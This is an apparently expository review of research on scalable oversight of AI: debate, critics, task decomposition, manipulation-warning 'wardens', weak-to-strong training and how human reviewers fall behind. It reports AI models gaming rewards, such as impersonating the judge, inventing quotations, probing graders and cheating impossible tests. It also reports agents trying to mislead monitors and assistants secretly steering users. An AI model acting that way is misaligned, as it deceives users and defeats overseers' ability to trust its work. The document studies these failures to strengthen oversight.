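### Mistakes that critics share

A critic adds the most when it makes different mistakes from the reviewer and from the model it criticizes. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of failures, a critic also misses 40%, and the developer catches every failure that either of them notices. If their misses are independent, 16% of failures get past both. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share is

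0.4² + ρ · 0.4 · 0.6.

With a correlation of 1, the critic adds nothing and 40% of failures still get through.

Shi and colleagues measured such correlations on their safety questions. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, although different companies built the two models. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41. In the example above, about 30% of failures would get past a pair of evaluators with a correlation of 0.60, and about 26% would get past a pair with a correlation of 0.41. Pairing a model with a person therefore catches more failures than pairing it with an equally accurate second model, but both pairs miss well over the 16% that would get past two evaluators with independent errors.

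A critic may share even more errors with a model if it is a copy of that model or had the same training. The developer then gets two approvals of the same mistake, and may be more confident than after one approval.

### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method assumes that the judge can follow the exchange, and that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for weak points.

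Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people answer questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

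Debate clearly did better than one-sided advice. But participants were still wrong after more than four in ten debates, when random guessing would be wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting point. They report that the benefit carried over to related questions that nobody had debated, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

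*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice.

Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. They also reviewed earlier experiments and found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. A judge can learn what a hidden text contains from a debate more easily than how to evaluate an argument.

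### Training with a debate

Training puts more pressure on raters and reward models than a single test does, because the model keeps learning what they approve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

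Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained the same model to also act as the critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

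The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited how many words it could use. It stopped following an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because only objections earned a reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably produce a critic that games the judge unless developers restrict it. Their word limit stopped the critic from winning by length but also left it less room to explain subtle errors.

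All of this work was in mathematics, where every answer was clearly right or wrong. It is still unclear whether debate helps on questions without such answers.

Debate also cannot expose a mistake that both sides make. For example, two nineteenth-century physicists could have debated the speed of light without either one questioning the assumption that light travels through an aether. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the same model played both sides, so both could have made the same mistakes.

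### Breaking a task into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a long report may be able to judge each of its claims. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the answers into one.

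The researchers tried this on questions where the model had little confidence in its overall answer. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The test used only 122 questions from eight collections, so each figure comes from a small number of questions.

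Accuracy did not improve on three collections about detecting deception. When the question was whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model split it into parts about the conversation's surface topic, such as gardening advice, so people could answer every part correctly without anyone considering whether the AI was being deceptive.

Checking work part by part can only catch errors that show up in at least one part. A lease summary can leave out the notice period even if every sentence in it is correct, and a reviewer who checks it sentence by sentence will approve it. Ten reviewers who each read one of ten safety papers could likewise miss a doubtful assumption that all ten papers share.

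### Choosing between the person and the AI

People and AI systems make partly different mistakes, so a developer could combine them by using whichever answer is more likely to be right. Researchers ask both the person and the AI for an answer and a confidence rating, use questions with known answers to learn how reliable those ratings are, and then choose the more trustworthy answer to each new question. Two studies in 2026 tested this method, and the table shows how often each approach gave the right answer.

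| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two answers | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Gain from choosing by confidence | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The gains are measured against the better of the two sources. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study was far too small to detect an effect of 0.4 points. The figure from Shi and colleagues is an average over 260 combinations of test collection, model and confidence measure. It stayed negative even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results.

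Choosing between sources by confidence works only if a source is less confident when it is wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was correct. This seriously limits the method's ability to catch missed failures, because the system never sends a confidently wrong answer to a person.

Showing people the AI's suggestions can also make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave one group three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with a reason for each. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, the majority answer was right 36.7% of the time among unaided people and 20.6% of the time among people who saw the suggestions. Another group worked through parts of the question that Gemini had mostly filled in. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini had got wrong it fell from 36.2% to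 21.8%.

With Gemini's help, people were more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, a decline that a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss. When Shi and colleagues asked people to judge detailed plans for unsafe actions, the miss rate was 10.3% without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's suggestions and 15.1% with Gemini's. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the change.

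The form of the help may matter. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. A reviewer given the notice clause still has to compare it with the summary, a step the AI's verdict would let them skip.

### An adviser that warns of manipulation

Evaluators sometimes go wrong because an AI system is steering them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with the help of an AI assistant. In half of the conversations, the assistant had a hidden instruction to push a bad option, and it succeeded 65.4% of the time. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything. With a warden, the manipulation succeeded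 30.4% of the time.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation. It also gave the least protection in that task, a 19-point reduction that could be due to chance.

Whether the warden is worth using despite these false alarms depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the study, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions in those 10 conversations and cause about 85 in the other 990. If both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. Decisions that result from manipulation may well be more harmful, though, and some of the decisions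 changed by false alarms did little harm. For example, people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder often offered to send the necessary files instead.

The warden can help only when manipulation leaves signs in the conversation. An adviser who sincerely recommends the wrong fund leaves no such signs, and a warden that makes the same mistake about the fund would have no reason to object.

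### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A developer may also be able to train a model that outperforms the people who supervised it. To study this, researchers use a small, weak model in place of the people. A stronger model learns from examples the weak model has labeled, and the researchers compare its performance with that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 75%, of the gap.

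*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for better ways to do this. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task about which chatbot answer people preferred, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods, and recovered 97% after five more days. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, two areas it was not developed on. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse.

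When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own production training, performance improved by half a point, which could be noise. They suspect the problem was how they applied the method.

Training on weak labels can work when the strong model already has the ability and the labels only have to indicate which ability to use. But the strong model can also pick up habits that its supervisors share, such as approving every confident summary. Results with small models as supervisors therefore don't show how well the method would work with human supervisors, whose errors may follow different patterns. The researchers could measure progress only because they had the correct labels, which a developer lacks for the tasks where the method would be most useful.

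### Getting a model to report what it knows

Some of the agents' methods relied on the strong model's internal activity. One used the fact that if answer A is better than answer B, it should still be better when their order is reversed. The method searched for an internal pattern that reliably reversed when the answers swapped places. It needed no correct labels to find the pattern, and used the weak model's labels only to determine which direction meant "better". Combined with further training, the method recovered 93% of the gap.

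This is a small step toward what Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted in their guarded diamond example, a way to make an AI system report what it knows. But a pattern that stands for "the answer a typical rater would prefer" also reverses when the answers swap places. Christiano and his co-authors worried about the same problem, because a system trained to answer questions about the diamond might learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two patterns give the same result whenever raters are right and differ only on the failures that fool raters, for which the developer has no correct labels.

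Other attempts to use internal activity have been less successful, including the detector that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried in 2024. Shi and colleagues tried to predict from a small model's internal activity whether its answers were correct, so that people could take over when the model was wrong. None of their methods consistently did better than the model alone or the people alone, whichever was better.

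### Agents that game the score

The agents in the April study also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and chose it. In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program. Some found the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

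None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the first. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries. They could do so because they understood how the tricks worked, but they could not count any tricks they did not understand.

Testing a method on new data catches many tricks, but not all of them. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the training problems also scored well on harder test problems from the same subject, because those problems shared those patterns. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely different tasks.

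### Judging how an output was produced

An agent can make correct predictions either by learning from the weak supervisor or by running the programs, and an evaluator has to look at what the agent did to find out which. This is *process-based* evaluation, while *output-based* evaluation considers only the result. Process-based evaluation assumes that the evaluator has an accurate record of the process and can tell a good step from a bad one.

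Chen, Wen and Kirchner used both kinds in a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to describe each new training method in writing before they saw any results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions, and another checked that the code matched the description. After each run, a third monitor read the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning.

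The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent re-ran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, in ten it used training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one category. One agent planned to use a banned kind of data and noted that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these methods was the one the researchers reported for any task.

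The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognized. The monitors used the same model as the agents, so they may have the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Humans or AI systems that judge a process can also reject a good method because it looks wrong to them, as AlphaGo's move 37 did to some commentators.

### Letting benchmarks decide

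The agents in the August study tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small, openly available AI models, including deception, sycophancy, and giving harmful help in response to trick requests. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public benchmarks already existed for them. They argue that the work was comparatively safe to automate because fixes were judged by objective benchmarks rather than by fallible humans.

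Each agent could train a model for about 30 minutes and then received a combined score from three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero unless it improved on every benchmark, which made it harder to win by exploiting a single test. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden, and the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems. The improvements also held on larger models, and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior.

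The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed ideas. This comparison favored the agents because they could revise a method after seeing its score and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by luck.

The benchmarks removed human judgment from each decision, but people still chose and checked the benchmarks. For each one, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. If a flaw affects 5% of a benchmark's examples, there is a 28% chance that none of the 25 contains it. AI models scored some of the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the simulated conversations, and misleading answers that fool one Claude model may well fool another.

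One likely failure passed the researchers' checks even though a benchmark measured it. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, using benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell after training with the reported methods on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Every method still passed, because the benchmark used only 200 prompts and the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain drops on all ten problems, although some of them used the same starting model, so the results are not fully independent.

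A benchmark also cannot detect a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues mention failures that are new or rare, and ones that may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In their main experiment, no score measured such failures, so a method that made them worse would have lost no points.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimize for only one benchmark. The improvement did not generalize, so a model's score on a test for a problem could rise without the problem getting much better. They could discover this only because they had other tests for the same problem.

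## Whether evaluators fall further behind as AI improves

Reviewers can miss a growing share of an AI system's failures even while the work they approve becomes more reliable. The total harm from missed failures, H, depends on four quantities: the number of outputs (N), the share of outputs that are failures (e), the miss rate (m), and the average harm a missed failure does (h). Multiplying them gives

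H = N · e · m · h.

Suppose a developer replaces an AI system that writes lease summaries with a better one. The new system fails in 5% of summaries instead of 20%, but its failures are subtler, so reviewers miss 80% of them instead of 30%. It is also cheaper, so customers eventually order ten times as many summaries.

| | Old system | New system | New system, ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
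| Summaries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| Failures caught | 140 | 10 | 100 |
| Missed failures | 60 | 40 | 400 |
| Missed failures as a share of all summaries | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of failures caught | 70% | 20% | 20% |

A tenant who orders one summary is safer with the new system. But reviewers catch 20% of failures instead of 70%, and an insurer who pays for every missed failure faces 400 claims instead of 60. People can reasonably disagree about whether things have improved, depending on which of these measures they care about.

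With ten times the output, missed failures would stay at 60 only if reviewers missed just 12% of failures or the system failed in 0.75% of summaries. Total harm could also stay the same if the average missed failure did 15% as much harm as before. But the average harm may well rise, because people give more important work to more capable systems. The extra summaries also help more tenants, so a higher count of missed failures does not by itself make the new system worse overall. The count matters most when a single missed failure could do irreversible damage.

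The four quantities also affect one another. If reviewers have time to check only 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries and catch 70% of the failures in those, they miss 93% of all failures, even if no failure has become harder to recognize.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people will find it especially hard to catch errors in AI-written alignment research. They consider a plan in which developers first confirm that a group of AI agents is not scheming, then have those agents help research how to make the next generation safe. The results feed into an estimate of how likely that next generation is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers release the new agents, which help assess the generation after them, and people hand over more of the work each time.

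Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail because the agents' research looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next generation. They give five reasons to expect errors in the agents' research to be harder to spot than errors in human research.

One reason evaluators may fall further behind is that training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this, although faults in its setup make the size of the effect uncertain. Human researchers also try to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think this pressure is stronger on research done by AI. It should be weaker wherever a program or a good critic checks the work.

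AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose. But unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to catch. Few scholars invent an entire article, for example, but a reader who looks up an invented reference will notice at once. Reviewers can also add each new kind of mistake to a checklist. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do, so people may be well placed to catch some AI mistakes, though that result concerns answering questions, not reviewing research.

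Agents trained on the same data or with the same reward model tend to make the same mistakes, which supports the claim that AI research will contain more shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues add that shared errors can appear suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model cannot interfere with its own training. If a new model learns to do so, the conclusions of all those papers become unreliable at once.

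A safety assessment based on thousands of papers is also harder to check than one based on ten, because it has many more hidden connections and reviewers have less time for each paper. Developers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice.

Future safety arguments may use ideas that people cannot follow, though there are no examples so far. Formal verification lets people trust a proof they cannot follow, but only if someone can state the claim exactly. Nobody has an exact definition of a system that is not scheming.

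Current models already make errors on difficult research tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But they say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so their argument is mainly a forecast about harder tasks and more capable agents.

### Too much confidence, and no safe way to find out

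Even if every paper is sound, a developer can become overconfident by treating papers that share an assumption as independent evidence, as in the earlier example of ten papers that each halve the odds of scheming.

A reader who knows this can give AI-written research less weight. If the reader treats the ten papers as equivalent to two independent ones, the estimated probability of scheming falls only from 50% to 20%. In that case hidden errors would slow the research down without creating false confidence. This is a serious reply to Bowkis and colleagues, but the reader still has to judge how much to discount the papers, which is hard and can't be checked against known answers. The developer also has to be willing to wait when the estimate is 20%.

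In most fields, later experiments or real-world use eventually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment, this may happen only after developers have released a dangerous system. They accept that developers can test their methods on today's models, whose misbehavior is often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. But they question whether methods that work on these models will work on systems more capable than people.

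In experiments by Chen and colleagues, fixes that AI agents found for small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But benchmarks could already measure all the failures in these experiments.

### Training on easier tasks

If people cannot reliably judge an agent's work on a hard task, developers could train the agent on a related task that they can judge and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because its predictions are easy to score.

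Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training is only as good as the honesty tests. If those tests miss a kind of dishonesty, an agent could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it too. AI systems already perform well on some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to people being good judges of writing. Developers would need either a theory that predicts which skills carry over to the hard task or a better way to judge that task.

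Breaking the hard task into parts leaves some judgments just as difficult. For example, to assess whether a new system is scheming, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree about that. The assessor then has to combine many uncertain answers that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods do not handle this step well. They accept that breaking up a task is still useful if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. It is not yet known whether people do so in alignment research.

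### AI systems that persuade better than experts

Evaluators often rely on an AI system's own explanation of its work, so they are more likely to miss failures if the system becomes more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

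The AI systems moved participants' opinions 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale than randomly chosen people did. They also moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

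The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The limit also cut the system's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

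Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

This finding is worrying for evaluators who read long AI-written reports, but the experiments did not measure how often people miss errors. Participants gave opinions on policy and were not asked to check facts or paid for accuracy. The AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. But an evaluator who approves an answer the day they read it may have no later chance to reconsider.

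Hackenburg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which AI systems persuaded people about as well as other people did but could not match professional debaters. AI systems have therefore probably become more persuasive, although the studies used different tasks. The experiment with shorter messages also suggests that developers can defend against AI persuasion by limiting how much a system writes to the person judging it, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic.

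### What happens as the gap in ability widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success depends on how much more capable the system it oversees is. They had AI models play games in which one model tried to get away with something and a usually weaker one tried to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead gives a player about a 91% chance of winning. If the overseer's skill at the game is G and the other player's skill is S, the overseer's chance of success is

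p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − G)/400)).

Each skill improves with a model's general ability, but not always at the same rate. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points stronger in general ability than its overseer. The estimates assume that models of intermediate strength oversee one another in a chain wherever that helps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Which side improves faster with general ability |
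|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) | Overseer |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Overseen model |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% | Overseer |

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than the models they were watching, which is good news if overseers keep improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer starts out less skilled at a game than the model it watches, and that its skill rises by 0.8 points for each point of general ability while the model's rises by 0.4. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the gap in skill shrinks by 40 points, but if only the model gains them, the gap grows by 40.

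| | Overseer is 400 points behind | Both then improve by 400 points | Only the overseen model improves by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching improves faster | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| Getting away with it improves faster | 14% | 6% | 2% |

People without AI tools are in the last column, because their ability stays roughly the same from one model to the next. People with AI critics may be closer to the middle column, if the critics improve along with the models and people understand the critiques.

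A chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in smaller steps, much like the plan Bowkis and colleagues consider, but every step has to succeed. In one example from Engels and colleagues, the overseen model is 500 points stronger in general ability and 300 points better at the game. The formula gives a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two, and 11% with five. A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation, and with a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of ten successes in a row is 35%.

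These games provide weak evidence about human evaluators because the overseers were all AI models playing roles in short games. Engels and colleagues also measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect which answers people like. They say that the faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. Stronger models did better in that game because they more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to fool the overseer, so the low success rate in the table does not mean that stronger models hid faults better.

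*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that earlier work found weak AI judges can oversee stronger models in some settings but fail when the gap between them becomes too large. Researchers do not yet know how large a gap human evaluators can handle, because they have not measured people on the same scale as the AI judges.

### People who stop checking

As AI improves, evaluators can also miss more failures because they check less. Suppose a careful check of a lease summary takes $5 worth of time and always finds a failure, and a missed failure costs $40. When 20% of summaries fail, a check prevents an average loss of $8, which is more than the check costs. When only 5% fail, it prevents an average loss of $2, so a sensible reviewer stops checking. The reviewer then misses every failure instead of none, but the average cost per summary falls from $5 to $2.

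The reviewer may make the wrong decision if they underestimate the harm. Suppose one failure in a hundred costs $10,000. The average missed failure then costs about $140, so if 5% of summaries fail, a check still saves $7 on average. But only one summary in 2,000 contains a $10,000 failure, so the reviewer may stop checking long before seeing one.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people who described a similar trade-off. They checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or trusted the AI. One said that an invented article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. In the lease example, reviewers go from catching 140 failures per 1,000 summaries to catching 10, so they get far fewer such reminders.

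*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a decline in human oversight can reinforce itself. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention and lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If a developer then trains the agent on their approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage even less checking. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem as an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

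Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents are improving faster than people can adapt to them. They also argue that people's experience of learning to use search engines is a poor guide, because a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that people are expected to authorize. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. The paper draws on automation research and user reports, and does not measure how people's checking of AI work changes as models improve.

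The volume of work can have the same effect on a careful reviewer. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the news site InfoQ reported that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week. Spending twenty minutes on each would take about eleven full-time reviewers. The figure does not measure how carefully Stripe's staff review the changes or how many faults they miss.

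Companies may also find that involving people adds little to the scores they track. Chen and colleagues ran their research agents 30 times with a starting idea from an experienced human researcher and 30 times without one, and the results were similar. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. These scores came from benchmarks, so a developer who removed people on this basis would miss anything those people might have noticed outside the benchmarks.

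### The case that evaluators will keep up

Better AI systems may need less checking, because if they make few enough errors, evaluators can miss most of them without much harm. In Potts and Sudhof's comparison, newer models failed much less often than older ones, though the AI annotator may have overlooked some failures. But improvement does not reduce every kind of error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better increased how often they invented tools or misreported what a tool had done.

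More capable systems could also make their work easier to check, for example by pointing to the clause that supports each sentence of a lease summary. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, people checked AI work more when checking took less effort or when mistakes mattered more to them. This suggests some missed failures come from badly designed tools, which developers can improve.

A more detailed account of an agent's work is not necessarily easier to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries between them, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short report can hide the step where the decisive action took place.

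Better critics are probably the strongest reason for optimism, since they can improve along with the systems they criticize. In the lease example, if critics halved the miss rate from 80% to 40%, missed failures would fall from 400 to 200 in 10,000 summaries. That is still more than the old system's 60, but only 2% of summaries would contain a missed failure, compared with 6% under the old system. Critics would help less with failures they share with the system.

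### Measurements that are missing

To find out whether evaluators are falling behind, researchers would have to give outputs from several generations of AI systems to similar groups of people under the same conditions. They would need gold labels for the outputs and would have to record the error rate, miss rate, wrongful rejection rate and time spent, with and without AI help. Each of the main studies lacks part of this. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion, and Engels and colleagues used AI overseers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that nearly all the evidence on human oversight it draws on predates agents that work on long tasks.

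These measurements become more expensive as AI improves. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40% takes about 350 failures from each system. To find that many, researchers have to label about 1,750 outputs from a system that fails 20% of the time, and 7,000 from one that fails 5% of the time. At $10 a label, the cost per system rises from $17,500 to $70,000. Researchers could use harder tasks to get more failures, but then a higher miss rate might reflect the tasks and not the system.

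Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing ways of helping non-experts judge tasks that only experts can otherwise judge, with the experts providing the gold labels. They also suggest having an agent continue a finished research project from its original notes, without having seen the results, and comparing its conclusions with what the human researchers found. Repeating either test with each new model would show whether a given form of help keeps up as models improve, at least on questions that some people can answer.

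Companies could collect some of this evidence during ordinary work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that a record of accepted and rejected outputs does not distinguish careful approval from rubber-stamping. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and tracking how many the reviewer catches and how long each review takes. If reviews got shorter and reviewers missed more of the planted errors, a company would know that its reviewers were checking less, but not how many real failures they had missed.

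Harm per missed failure is the hardest of the four quantities to measure, because someone has to discover a failure before anyone can estimate the harm it caused. A company could trace each failure that surfaces later to the person who approved the work and record the damage. Those records would cover wrong notice periods well, since tenants find out about them, but would omit failures that nobody ever connects to an AI system.
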